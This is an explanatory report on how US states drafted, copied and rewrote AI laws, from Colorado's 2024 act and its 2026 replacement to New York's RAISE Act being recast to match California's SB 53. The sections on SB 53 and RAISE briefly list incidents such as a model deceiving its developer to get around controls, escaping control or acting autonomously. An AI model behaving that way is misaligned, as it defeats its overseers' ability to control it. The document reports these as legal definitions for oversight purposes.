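- Developers had to tell deployers what kinds of data they had trained the system on, what its limitations were and how they had tested it for discrimination. They had to publish a summary of how they managed these risks. If a developer learned that its system had caused discrimination, or probably had, it had 90 days to inform the attorney general and every known deployer.
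- Deployers had to run a risk management program, complete an impact assessment for each system at least once a year and after any substantial modification, and check annually that the system was not discriminating. They had to notify people before a decision. After an adverse one they had to give the main reasons, a chance to correct wrong data and an appeal, with human review where technically feasible.

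A company that followed these steps was legally presumed to have used reasonable care, though the attorney general could try to rebut the presumption.

The drafters of Colorado's law anticipated duplication and included provisions that recognized work done under other laws and standards. An impact assessment that a company completed for another law also satisfied Colorado's if it was reasonably similar in scope and effect. If Connecticut had passed the same bill, a company would not have needed a separate assessment for Colorado. Deployers could also base their risk programs on a framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, or on an international standard.

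Polis signed the bill on May 17, 2024, with a letter explaining his reservations. He warned of a "complex compliance regime" for companies in Colorado and wrote that a patchwork of state rules could hold back innovation and competition. He also questioned the decision to regulate discriminatory results regardless of intent. He preferred a single federal approach and, failing that, wanted legislators to amend the law before it took effect in February 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Sweeping Colorado AI Bill Signed by Governor as He Urges Changes* (2024) reports that the Consumer Technology Association, an industry group, and others had urged him to reject the bill.

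The attorney general's office testified that the bill had too few guardrails. Ruthie Barko of TechNet, an industry group that had negotiated amendments to the bill, said that most of the industry's concerns remained and that Colorado could become an island of regulation.

Barko's description was accurate, but Colorado was an island partly because Lamont had blocked the matching bill in Connecticut. Lamont had said he did not want fifty states each doing their own thing, or Connecticut going first. Reluctance to go first weakens any plan to harmonize laws one state at a time. Companies save little from a common text until several states have adopted it, while the first state has to defend the full cost of the rule to its own employers.

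### Connecticut, Virginia and Texas

In Connecticut, Maroney revised his bill for the 2025 session. The Senate passed it, but Lamont still opposed it and the House did not vote on it. Pluribus News' *Conn. Sen. James Maroney, on the challenge of passing AI regulation* reported that Maroney planned to try again after this second defeat. By September 2026 the legislature's AI working group was meeting to begin discussing how the state should approach the technology, according to Connecticut Senate Democrats' *Connecticut's AI Working Group Holds Inaugural Meeting* (2026).

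Virginia came closer to matching Colorado. Its bill, HB 2094, drew on both Colorado's law and a model bill from the working group, according to the National Law Review. Michelle Maldonado, a member of the steering committee, sponsored the bill, and both chambers narrowly passed it in February 2025. Governor Glenn Youngkin, a Republican, vetoed it in March. He argued that it would burden AI companies, that Virginia would lose jobs and investment, and that existing laws on discrimination and consumer protection already covered the harms. These objections would apply equally if every state had enacted the same bill.

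The Texas bill passed only after Capriglione removed most of what it shared with Colorado's. His first version, HB 1709, would have imposed similar duties on developers and deployers to guard against discrimination. After months of criticism, much of it from fellow conservatives, he replaced it in March 2025 with HB 149, which Governor Greg Abbott signed that June. HB 149 forbids companies from developing or deploying AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and provides that a disparate impact is not enough by itself to prove intent. It doesn't require private companies to carry out impact assessments. The law also created a sandbox, a program in which companies can test AI products under relaxed rules.

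Texas and Colorado therefore passed laws on the same subject that took opposite positions on the main issue. An employer whose hiring tool unintentionally screened out older applicants would have breached Colorado's duty if it had failed to take reasonable care, but would not have broken the new Texas law. The two laws would not have conflicted, since an employer that met Colorado's standard would also have met the Texas one, but it would have had to pay the cost of complying with Colorado's.

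Most legislatures were moving toward narrower subjects by then. Gluck and colleagues found that the most commonly enacted frameworks of 2025 dealt with chatbots, AI in health care and safeguards for innovation.

### Colorado replaces its law

Colorado's legislators began trying to amend SB 24-205 almost as soon as Polis signed it. A failed 2025 proposal would have postponed the law until January 2027, and some of its duties until April 2028 for businesses with fewer than 250 employees and April 2029 for those with fewer than 100. In a special session that August, legislators could agree only on moving the law's effective date from February to June 30, 2026. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026) reports that the attempts spanned two years and three legislative sessions.

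*Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement of the old law on April 27, 2026, in a suit brought by Elon Musk's company xAI. Attorney General Phil Weiser confirmed that he would not enforce the law while its replacement was pending, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* (2026). Rodriguez introduced the replacement, SB 26-189, on May 1, and Polis signed it on May 14. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) records votes of 34–1 in the Senate and 57–6 in the House. Rodriguez told CBS News (2026) that his earlier law was "pretty aggressive" and that he had perhaps been a little ahead of his time.

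The new law takes effect on January 1, 2027. It covers automated decision-making technology, meaning software that processes personal data to produce scores, rankings, recommendations or similar outputs about individuals. The comparison below uses the 2024 text and the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026).

| | 2024 law | 2026 law |
|---|---|---|
| Role of the system | Makes the decision or is a substantial factor in it | Materially influences the decision |
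| Duty to prevent discrimination | Reasonable care by developers and deployers | None beyond existing discrimination law |
| Deployer's internal work | Risk program, annual impact assessment and annual review | Records, kept for three years |
| Developer's reports | Documents for deployers, public summary, reports of discrimination to the attorney general | Documents for deployers and notice of material updates |
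| Notice before a decision | Notice to the consumer, with a description of the system | A prominent public notice is enough |
| After an adverse decision | Reasons, correction of data and appeal, with human review if technically feasible | Explanation within 30 days, correction of data and human review if commercially reasonable |

Suppose a landlord's screening software gives low scores to a disproportionate number of disabled applicants. Under the 2024 law, the landlord would have had to check for that pattern every year, and the software company would have had to tell the state if it discovered the pattern. Under the 2026 law, a rejected applicant can learn that software played a role, correct a wrong entry and ask for a person to reconsider the decision. But the 2026 law doesn't require anyone to look for the pattern, and an applicant who sees only one rejection is unlikely to find it.

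The replacement is stronger than the old law in some respects. The person who reviews a decision must have the authority to override it, must consider the primary evidence and may not simply default to the software's output. If an applicant sues under existing discrimination law, the court decides how much of the fault belongs to the developer and how much to the deployer. Contracts that shift liability for a company's own discrimination onto the other party are void. These provisions could encourage both companies to test their products, although no provision requires it.

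The new law also makes allowances for companies that already answer to other regulators. Lenders can use the notices that federal credit law requires if those notices contain the necessary information. Insurers that follow Colorado's existing rules on algorithms count as compliant in their insurance business, and most health-care providers are exempt from the main duties except in employment decisions. Until 2030, the attorney general must give a company 60 days to fix a violation that can be fixed, unless the company broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first year, assuming enforcement would need 0.4 of a full-time employee.

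### What defeated the shared text

Nobody can show that the cost of compliance defeated it, because no company ever had to comply with the 2024 law, so nobody could measure the cost. Opponents relied on projections such as the Chamber of Commerce's national estimate. Fear of the cost was certainly influential. Polis, Lamont and Youngkin, who had all been successful in business before they ran for office, worried that regulation would drive away AI businesses.

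Federal pressure came too late to explain the early defeats. Lamont threatened his first veto in the spring of 2024, when Biden was president and the White House was promoting rules against algorithmic discrimination. Polis wrote his letter that May. By the time Youngkin vetoed Virginia's bill, President Trump had taken office and changed the federal position, but Congress had not yet taken up the moratorium. Federal action mattered more in 2026. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) lists the administration's preemption efforts among the concerns behind the repeal, and the lawsuit gave supporters of the old law a reason to accept a weaker one. But federal pressure did not stop other kinds of AI law. The Associated Press' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations. Some are forging ahead* (2026) reported in June that states were increasingly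 regulating AI, six months after Trump had warned them not to.

The content of the rules is the best explanation. Texas removed the duty to guard against unintended discrimination and the related assessments, and Colorado later did the same. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) identifies the end of the duty to prevent discrimination as a central change, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) describes a new framework of transparency, documentation and consumer rights. Legislators voted almost unanimously for notices and a right to human review, but they were far more divided over making thousands of ordinary businesses check their own decisions for bias.

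The effect of lobbying is harder to separate from the effect of the content, since industry groups lobbied against these same provisions. Lobbying probably explains why governors and legislators paid so much attention to them, and why an attorney general's office that wanted more guardrails had less effect on the outcome. The votes alone do not show how many legislators were persuaded by the argument and how many by the lobbying.

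The working group brought together legislators and had no governor on its steering committee, but the decisive opposition came from governors. Later, in October 2026, Governor Wes Moore of Maryland began forming a bipartisan group of governors on AI, according to CBS News' *Wes Moore forms bipartisan governors group on AI, citing federal inaction* (2026).

### Whether matching laws would have satisfied opponents

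Identical laws in twenty states would have met some of the objections, including Barko's complaint about an island of regulation and Polis's remark about a patchwork. Employers would have needed one risk program and, because of the clause on similar assessments, one impact assessment for each comparable set of systems.

Most of the other objections would have remained. Youngkin did not complain that Virginia's bill differed from Colorado's. Lamont opposed a text that closely matched Colorado's. In its national estimate, the Chamber treats a uniform version of Colorado's law as the harm. Companies could still argue that they were never offered real uniformity, because only one state enacted the text. They might have tolerated a strict rule if it had been the only one. But the EU's AI Act is such a rule, and in May 2026 EU institutions agreed to delay implementing it. Goodwin cites the delay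 as part of the same reaction against overregulation.

The defeat has also left companies with some of the differences between state rules that the working group meant to prevent. California's privacy regulations on automated decisions require compliance from January 1, 2027, the day Colorado's new law takes effect. Wilson Sonsini (2026) explains that the California rules apply when a business uses technology to "substantially replace" human judgment in a significant decision, and that they give consumers notice, access to information and a right to opt out. Colorado's law applies if the technology materially influences the decision, and it offers human review afterward instead of an opt-out beforehand. A lender whose staff seriously weigh an automated score before deciding could therefore fall under Colorado's law but not California's. A lender that lets the software decide would have to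 build an opt-out for Californians and a review process for Coloradans.

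## Model bills and who writes them

The lawmakers' working group was one source of shared text. Companies, advocacy groups and professional associations also write model bills, usually with brackets where a legislator fills in the name of the state and its agencies. A finished draft appeals to legislators who deal with hundreds of subjects and have little technical help. Whoever writes the draft also chooses its definitions, which can determine whether the law applies to the writer's own products.

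### How Workday's draft reached six legislatures

Workday sells human resources software to more than half of the Fortune 500. It wrote a bill on automated decision tools, meaning software that uses AI to make, or help make, decisions about people. *How software giant Workday is driving state legislation to regulate AI*, Suzanne Smalley's March 2024 article in The Record, compared a confidential copy of Workday's draft with bills that legislators had introduced since January in California, Connecticut, Illinois, New York, Rhode Island and Washington. All six closely resembled central parts of the draft.

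The text reached legislators in several ways. Workday executives sent it to Senator Maroney, and one of them presented the company's approach to his working group that March. Clyde Shavers, a Washington state representative, wrote his bill with help from Workday and other technology companies, and spoke to a California legislator whose bill Workday also supported. Workday told The Record that it had not lobbied on AI governance in Illinois or Rhode Island. If so, legislators there may have copied passages from other states' bills, perhaps without knowing who first wrote them.

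Introducing a bill is easier than passing one. Colorado, the only state to enact a broad law on automated decisions in 2024, was not one of the six. In Maryland, Workday's lobbying had not led to a bill.

Workday sells in every state, so it had a commercial reason to want matching laws. Chandler Morse, its vice president for corporate affairs, told Maryland legislators that a common model would keep regulation from collapsing "under its own weight". The company also had an interest in what the common model required. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40, was suing Workday over more than 100 job rejections, alleging that its software was more likely to turn down applicants who were Black, disabled or over 40. Workday said the suit had no merit.

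### Two definitions of the same kind of software

The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, a group that brings discrimination cases, published a rival model bill in December 2023. One clause from each draft shows how much the two differ.

Workday's draft applied only to a tool that a company had developed, marketed or modified to be "the controlling factor in making a consequential decision". The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Online Civil Rights Act* (2023) covers both an algorithm that makes such a decision and one that "facilitates human decision making".

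Suppose an employer's software ranks 500 applicants, and a recruiter reads the top 20 applications and picks five people to interview. Under Workday's clause, the employer could argue that the law did not apply because the recruiter was in control. If that argument succeeded, the employer would not even have to tell applicants about the software, although nobody had read 480 of the applications. Under the Lawyers' Committee's clause, the law would cover the software just because it ranked the applicants.

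The duties differ as well. Workday's draft relied on impact assessments that a company could carry out itself, and it gave individuals no right to sue. The Lawyers' Committee would require a company to first assess whether the software could plausibly cause harm. If it could, the company must hire an independent auditor. The auditor cannot have worked on the software, and cannot be employed by, or have a direct financial interest in, a company that sells or uses it. Companies that use the software must repeat this process every year, and people harmed by the software can sue.

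Workday defended its clause by distinguishing decisions that AI controls from those in which an informed person uses its output and remains accountable. That distinction is reasonable. The Lawyers' Committee's text ignores it, so a shop that uses AI to summarize job applications would be covered and would have to pay for an audit, since it could hardly claim that harm from a hiring tool was implausible. The weakness of Workday's clause is that the company decides for itself whether its software is in control, and no outsider checks. Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told The Record that this "creates a loophole that swallows the entire law". Colorado's 2024 law fell between the two proposals, covering software that was a "substantial factor" in a decision.

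### Tracing copied text through 1,804 bills

Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues (2025) measured how often legislators reused such drafts in *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy*, a joint project of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and Brown University. They searched for terms such as "artificial intelligence" and "facial recognition" and collected 1,564 state bills and 240 federal ones, all introduced between January 2023 and mid-April 2025. They left out budget bills and Puerto Rico's bills, the latter of which are generally in Spanish.

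The researchers split each text into sentences and dropped those shorter than ten words. They then used software to compare every remaining sentence of a model bill with the sentences in each of the 1,804 bills, scoring similarity by how many insertions and deletions it takes to turn one into the other. They called a bill highly similar to a model if at least ten of the model's sentences scored 80% or more. Besides the Workday and Lawyers' Committee texts, they tested a model act from the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a membership organization for state legislators that favors limited government.

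| Model text | Similar bills in 2023 | 2024 | 2025, to mid-April | Where legislators introduced them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers' Committee | 4 | 3 | 5 | Congress (5), Illinois (2), Massachusetts (2), New York (2), Washington (1) |
| Workday | 3 | 5 | 1 | Illinois (3), California (2), New York, Oklahoma, Rhode Island and Washington (1 each) |
| ALEC | 0 | 2 | 2 | Indiana, North Carolina, Texas and Utah (1 each) |

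At most 25 bills, or 1.4% of the collection, closely resembled any of the three. That share understates the influence of the Workday and Lawyers' Committee drafts, because most AI bills are about other subjects, such as deepfakes or task forces. Pham and colleagues classified 319 bills as regulating AI systems in high-risk areas. Even if all 21 bills that matched those two drafts belong to this group, they make up only about 7% of it.

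The closest copy of the Lawyers' Committee's model bill was a federal bill, the U.S. Senate's *AI Civil Rights Act* (2024). It follows the model almost sentence by sentence, including the clause on software that facilitates human decisions, but omits the part on data security. This fits the model's purpose, since the Lawyers' Committee wrote it as a roadmap for Congress. A later version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *HR 6356* (2025), made a small change to the wording. The model covers acts likely to "contribute to a material effect" on, for example, access to a job, while *HR 6356* covers acts likely to "materially contribute" to access. The change could matter in court because a plaintiff would have to show that the software's own contribution was significant.

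Similar wording does not show who copied whom. Four of the Lawyers' Committee's matches date from 2023, but the group did not publish its text until that December. According to the Lawyers' Committee summary, the drafters borrowed from existing proposals, including a California bill and the federal Algorithmic Accountability Act, so some of the matching bills may be sources for the text rather than copies of it. Pham and colleagues also cannot tell whether the 2023 bills influenced Workday or Workday influenced the bills, because they do not know when the company shared its draft.

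They suggest that press coverage and opposition may partly explain why matches with Workday's text fell from five to one. The 2025 figure covers less than four months, but that is not the whole explanation, because matches with the Lawyers' Committee's text rose over the same period. Gluck and colleagues describe legislators turning toward narrower rules that year, which may also have contributed.

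The method misses some copying. Pham and colleagues used only the latest version of each bill, so they would not have seen language that a committee had already removed. They also cut the 245 longest bills to the passages around their search terms, which left 23% of the words on average. Connecticut's SB 2, one of the six bills in The Record's investigation, fell below their ten-sentence threshold. A bill that borrowed only the "controlling factor" clause would also fall below it, though that clause limits the law more than any other.

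Bills with a high score can also differ greatly in legal effect. Replacing "controlling" with "substantial" in a long sentence barely lowers the score but would bring many more hiring tools under the law. The ACLU has taken a side in this debate. It endorsed the AI Civil Rights Act, and one of its lawyers criticized Workday's draft in The Record. But the researchers published their search terms and thresholds, so others can check the counts.

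### ALEC's models and their sources

ALEC's members include more than 2,000 legislators, as well as companies and advocacy groups. Its process is more formal than Workday's. *Taxing Bias* (Taxpayers Protection Alliance, 2025) describes how the alliance, an advocacy group, drafted a bill against special taxes on AI. ALEC's public and private members voted to adopt the bill in July 2025, and legislators could then introduce it in their own states. Morabito's *State AI Policy Toolkit* (2026) presents it as one of seven ALEC model bills on AI.

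ALEC's *Model State Artificial Intelligence Act* creates an advisory office under the attorney general. The office looks for state rules that hinder AI and for gaps that leave people exposed to concrete harm. It can also sign agreements that give a company temporary relief, such as lower fines or time to fix a violation, for up to 12 months, with one extension of the same length. The whole act expires after a year unless the legislature renews it for another, which is a flaw in the template because a 12-month agreement signed a month after enactment could outlast the law that authorized it.

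Even if every state adopted this act, companies' duties would still differ from state to state, because each state's office would negotiate its own agreements. A company that wanted relief in ten states would need ten agreements.

ALEC took the idea from a Utah statute, SB 149 of 2024, according to its toolkit. The Utah bill that Pham and colleagues counted among the four similar to ALEC's model may therefore be the original. Much the same happened with the "right to compute", a rule that the government must show a compelling reason before it restricts the lawful use of computing. Morabito writes that Montana's law, which the governor signed in 2025, helped inspire ALEC's model. Gizmodo's *Right-to-Compute Laws Are Spreading Across the US as Electricity Bills Skyrocket* notes that the two are nearly identical, but this does not necessarily mean that Montana copied ALEC. ALEC Action's *Support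 for New Hampshire HB 1124, Relative to the Right to Compute* then promoted a bill built on the model. State Policy Network's *Right to Compute Explained* mentions an Ohio bill on the same subject.

The number of states with laws on a subject doesn't show how many used the wording of a model bill. Morabito reports that at least 46 states have laws on sexual deepfakes, and ALEC has offered two model bills on the subject since 2023. But Virginia passed its first such law in 2019, before ALEC offered either model.

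Other groups write model bills for the same audience. *Model Legislation on AI in the Workplace* (2026), a collection from the Communications Workers of America, contains unions' own texts. The Transparency Coalition, a nonprofit that promotes disclosure rules for AI, offered bills for the 2026 sessions, too late for the ACLU study to include them.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, proposed a transparency framework in July 2025. It would require the largest developers to publish how they assess and limit severe risks, disclose their test results and face penalties for lying about compliance. Anthropic suggested thresholds of about $100 million in annual revenue or $1 billion in yearly spending on research or equipment. California legislators were already considering SB 53, which has similar duties but a higher revenue threshold for the heavier ones. Other states later borrowed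 from SB 53.

### The insurance regulators' bulletin

The most widely adopted shared text on AI came from regulators. In December 2023, the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), whose members are the states' chief insurance regulators, approved a model bulletin on insurers' use of AI. By May 1, 2026, 24 states and the District of Columbia had adopted it, according to NAIC (2026).

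The first eleven states to adopt the NAIC model bulletin did so "with little or no customization", according to Quarles' *States Adopt NAIC Model Bulletin on Insurers' Use of AI*, a law firm's summary. Later adopters may have changed more, since NAIC warns that its list of adopting states does not show whether a state kept every element.

Adoption of the bulletin has slowed, from 20 states in 2024 to four in 2025 and none in the first four months of 2026. The list separates out California, Colorado, New York and Texas, which have their own rules or guidance. A national insurer therefore still faces different texts in three of the country's largest markets. Colorado's regulations for life insurers are more prescriptive than the bulletin, as InsureReinsure's *NAIC Model Bulletin on the Use of AI Systems by Insurers Adopted* (2024) points out.

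The regulators had an organization that could adopt a common text, the NAIC, while the legislators' working group had no power to do so. Fifteen states on the NAIC's existing technology committee drafted the bulletin together during 2023. The committee released three versions for comment before the final vote, according to Carlton Fields' *In the Big Top Spotlight*.

Regulators also needed fewer people to agree, because a commissioner can issue a bulletin without a legislative vote or a governor's signature. Insurance regulators in Connecticut and Virginia adopted this bulletin in 2024, although the governors of those states blocked the broader bills on high-risk AI.

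The bulletin's modest content probably mattered just as much. NAIC (2023) is a form with blanks for the state and date, and its stated purpose is to "remind" insurers about decisions that advanced technology makes or supports. That scope is broad, closer to the Lawyers' Committee's clause than to Workday's. But Kathleen Birrane, then Maryland's insurance commissioner, called the document an interpretive bulletin, and InsuranceNewsNet's *Regulators adopt AI bulletin for insurers after final debate over 'bias'* explains that it is neither a model law nor a regulation. It guides insurers in applying laws that already bind them. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *NAIC regulators debate the scope of AI guardrails*, the drafters deliberately left bias and harm undefined. They thus avoided the dispute over unintended discrimination that divided Colorado and Texas.

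Insurers may not have changed what they do in states that adopted the NAIC's model bulletin. Mondaq's *The Implications and Scope of the NAIC Model Bulletin* found little sign of significant enforcement in those states in 2025, though it advised insurers to document their AI programs and expect questions.

### Which shared texts spread

The bulletin spread widely, and early adopters made few changes to it, but it added little to existing law. Among texts that impose new duties, enacted state statutes have spread further than private drafts. A legislator who copies a statute can point to a state where it survived lobbying and a governor's review, and companies have already begun to comply with it.

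Several states copied Connecticut's privacy law, whose lead sponsor was Maroney, and The Record traces the industry's approach to Amazon's earlier work on privacy bills. Oklahoma's new privacy law mirrors Virginia's, according to *Oklahoma, Alabama enact weak privacy laws* (2026) from EPIC, a privacy advocacy group. EPIC had helped grade 19 state privacy laws, giving eight an F and none an A. The grades reflect its preference for stricter laws, but they show that states can converge on a text that critics consider weak.

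The Uniform Law Commission, which exists to write matching statutes, has had less success in this field. It approved a uniform privacy act in 2021, but the states that later passed comprehensive privacy laws used other texts. None of the AI laws described so far came from the commission either.

Chatbot bills differ because legislators have no dominant text to work from. Fryc (2026), in *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker*, counted nearly 100 chatbot bills in 2026 and described the resulting rules as increasingly fragmented. Even the definition of a chatbot varies. Many bills exempt customer service tools, but Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* (2026) notes that they often leave unclear what happens when such a tool starts answering general questions.

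When one state copies another's statute, the two laws do not stay alike for long, because the first state can change its own. In February 2026 Washington's House passed HB 1170, a bill on labeling AI-generated content that drew on California's AI Transparency Act. California had amended that act the year before, and its legislators had just introduced a bill to amend it again, according to JD Supra's *Proposed State AI Law Update* (2026). To keep its law matched to California's, Washington would have to amend it each time California amended its own.

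## How New York's RAISE Act was rewritten to match California's SB 53

New York's legislature passed its own frontier AI bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025. That December, Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing almost all of it with the text of SB 53, which California had enacted in the meantime, and the bill's sponsors eventually accepted most of the replacement. The timing was unusual, because a state usually copies another's statute before its own legislature votes. Comparing the final law with the June text shows what New York gave up and how much of that was necessary for the laws to match.

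### What SB 53 requires

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. In his signing statement, he presented it as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

The law deals with catastrophic risk. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will help cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The model could do this by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack, or a crime such as murder or theft, with no meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user. Risks from information that is already public in a similar form do not count.

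Under SB 53, a frontier developer is anyone who trains, or starts to train, a model past the 10^26 threshold. The compute total includes later fine-tuning, so a model can cross the threshold after its original training run. Affiliates' revenue counts toward the $500 million that makes a developer a large frontier developer.

A large developer's safety framework must cover ten topics, including how the company decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, what it does about them, how it uses outside assessors and how it manages risks from models it uses internally. The company chooses its own danger thresholds and precautions, but it must follow the framework it publishes. If it makes a material change to the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

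Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified model. The basic report is short and covers items such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments and the results, and describe how much outside evaluators were involved. Developers can provide the required information in a system card, which many companies already publish with a new model.

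The 15-day deadline for reporting critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services applies to all frontier developers. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority, such as the police. The law recognizes four kinds of incident:

- unauthorized access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or injury (weights are the numbers that training produces, and whoever copies them can run the model);
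- harm that results when a catastrophic risk materializes;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Only deception is reportable before any harm has occurred.

SB 53 protects whistleblowers whose jobs involve assessing or managing the risk of such incidents. A frontier developer may not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible colleague about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the law. If an employee shows that such a report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel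 and give monthly updates to anyone who reports through it.

The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation of the law's publication and reporting rules, but only from large frontier developers. Smaller frontier developers must also publish transparency reports and report incidents, but the law sets no fine for failing to do so.

### Concessions in California's text

SB 53 was already a compromise when New York copied it. In 2024 Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, an earlier bill by SB 53's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener. That bill would have required safeguards and outside audits and banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. SB 53 left out the ban and relied on transparency.

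An audit requirement returned briefly in July 2025, when an Assembly committee amended SB 53 to require annual third-party audits of whether developers followed their own safety protocols. The requirement would have begun in 2030 to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for the July 16 hearing.

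By September, legislators had removed the audit requirement. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in its analysis for a September 11 hearing, listed this among many changes made "to address opposition concerns". Legislators had also raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. They had limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause harm, whereas the July version had covered any unauthorized access to a model's weights, even if no one was hurt.

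The committee recorded opposition from the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, both technology industry groups. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed the bill unless legislators amended it. Anthropic supported the bill. A state that copied the final text therefore adopted what California had negotiated with industry.

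### The text New York passed in June 2025

Two Democrats, Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores, sponsored New York's bill. The Senate passed it on June 12, when Gounardes compared basic AI safeguards to seatbelts and airbags, according to the New York State Senate (2025). SB 53 became law more than three months later, so New York's legislators had no enacted text to match.

The June version, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), covered companies based on how much they spent on computing. It defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost above $100 million, at average US cloud prices. The bill applied to companies that had trained at least one such model and had spent more than $100 million in total on computing to train them. It also covered distilled models, which are smaller models trained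 on a larger model's output to have similar abilities, if the computing for them cost more than $5 million.

A covered company had to write and implement a safety protocol before releasing a model, and to publish a redacted copy. State officials could ask for a fuller copy, with only the redactions that federal law required. The company also had to record its tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and to adopt appropriate safeguards. It could not release the model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, caused either by a weapon of mass destruction or by a model acting on its own in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it.

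The bill also required companies to report safety incidents, including near misses, within 72 hours of learning of one or having reason to believe one had occurred. Safety incidents included the theft or escape of a model's weights, the failure of critical controls, or a model acting in ways no user had asked for, if the event gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm.

This version did not require audits. An earlier print, also published by the New York State Senate, would have made companies hire an independent auditor every year and publish a redacted report. It also would have protected employees and contractors who reported dangers. The legislature dropped both provisions before the June vote. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), Bores said the whistleblower section was dropped because New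 York's labor law already covered most or all of the same conduct. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a law firm's summary, attributes the loss of both provisions to the governor's amendments, but the text the legislature sent to Hochul contains neither. New York and California both considered mandatory audits in 2025 and dropped them before either state had a law for the other to match.

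### The governor's rewrite and the December agreement

Hochul had until the end of 2025 to sign or veto the bill. New York governors can also sign a bill on condition that the legislature later passes agreed changes, known as a chapter amendment. MultiState explains that these changes can range from technical corrections to a serious weakening of the bill. The governor has a strong bargaining position because, without a deal, she may veto the bill.

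Governor Kathy Hochul's opening offer became public through leaks. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) reported on December 11 that she had crossed out the whole bill and replaced it with text nearly identical to SB 53. Lapowsky's *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act* gave a similar account, citing two people who had reviewed the changes. According to The American Prospect, the draft turned the safety protocol into a framework describing the developer's general approach and dropped the ban on releasing dangerous models. Legislators considered the California text too weak, and Route Fifty's *Hochul and legislative leaders play game of chicken with AI regulations* (2025) described an apparent stalemate. According to MultiState, Hochul reportedly threatened a veto if the legislature refused her changes.

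The two sides reached a deal within days, and Hochul signed the June bill on December 19. Bores introduced the agreed changes on January 6, 2026, as New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). On March 27, Hochul signed the Senate version, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which repealed and replaced the June text.

The June text was due to take effect 90 days after it became law. Counting from December 19, that date fell about a week before Hochul signed its replacement, so on paper New York briefly had the stricter law in force.

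The table groups the December agreement with S 8828 because the bill made the agreement law. The entries for Hochul's draft are based on press accounts.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act as passed, June 2025 | Hochul's draft, December 2025 | December 19 agreement, enacted as S 8828 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | More than 10^26 operations; heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing costs; some distilled models | Nearly the same text as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 |
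| Limit on release | None | No release if it would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm | None | None |
| Mandatory audits | None; removed before passage | None; removed before passage | None | None |
| Incident deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if danger is imminent | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours; 24 hours if danger is imminent |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations; court orders | Presumably as in SB 53 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
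| Oversight | Office of Emergency Services receives reports; attorney general enforces | Attorney general and homeland security division receive reports; attorney general enforces | Not reported | New office in the Department of Financial Services; attorney general seeks the main penalties |
| Effective date | January 1, 2026 | 90 days after signing | Not reported | January 1, 2027 |

### Which changes matched the laws and which weakened New York's

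Some changes made the two laws match without weakening New York's. S 8828 requires transparency reports, which the June text did not. It also requires large developers to send the state confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. Developers with less than $500 million in revenue must publish basic reports and report incidents if their models pass the 10^26 threshold, however little the computing cost. The casualty threshold is now more than 50 people, down from 100, and the list of dangers now includes a model that evades human control.

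The copied text also removed some conditions for holding a developer responsible for harm that another person inflicts. Under the June text, if a terrorist used a model to make a weapon, the harm counted only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor, the attack was a foreseeable and probable consequence, and reasonable precautions could have prevented or reduced it. S 8828 instead requires that the model's development or use would materially contribute to the harm. The definition of danger that New York took from California is therefore broader, but it mainly determines what a company must assess and report, whereas the old one also determined what a company could not release.

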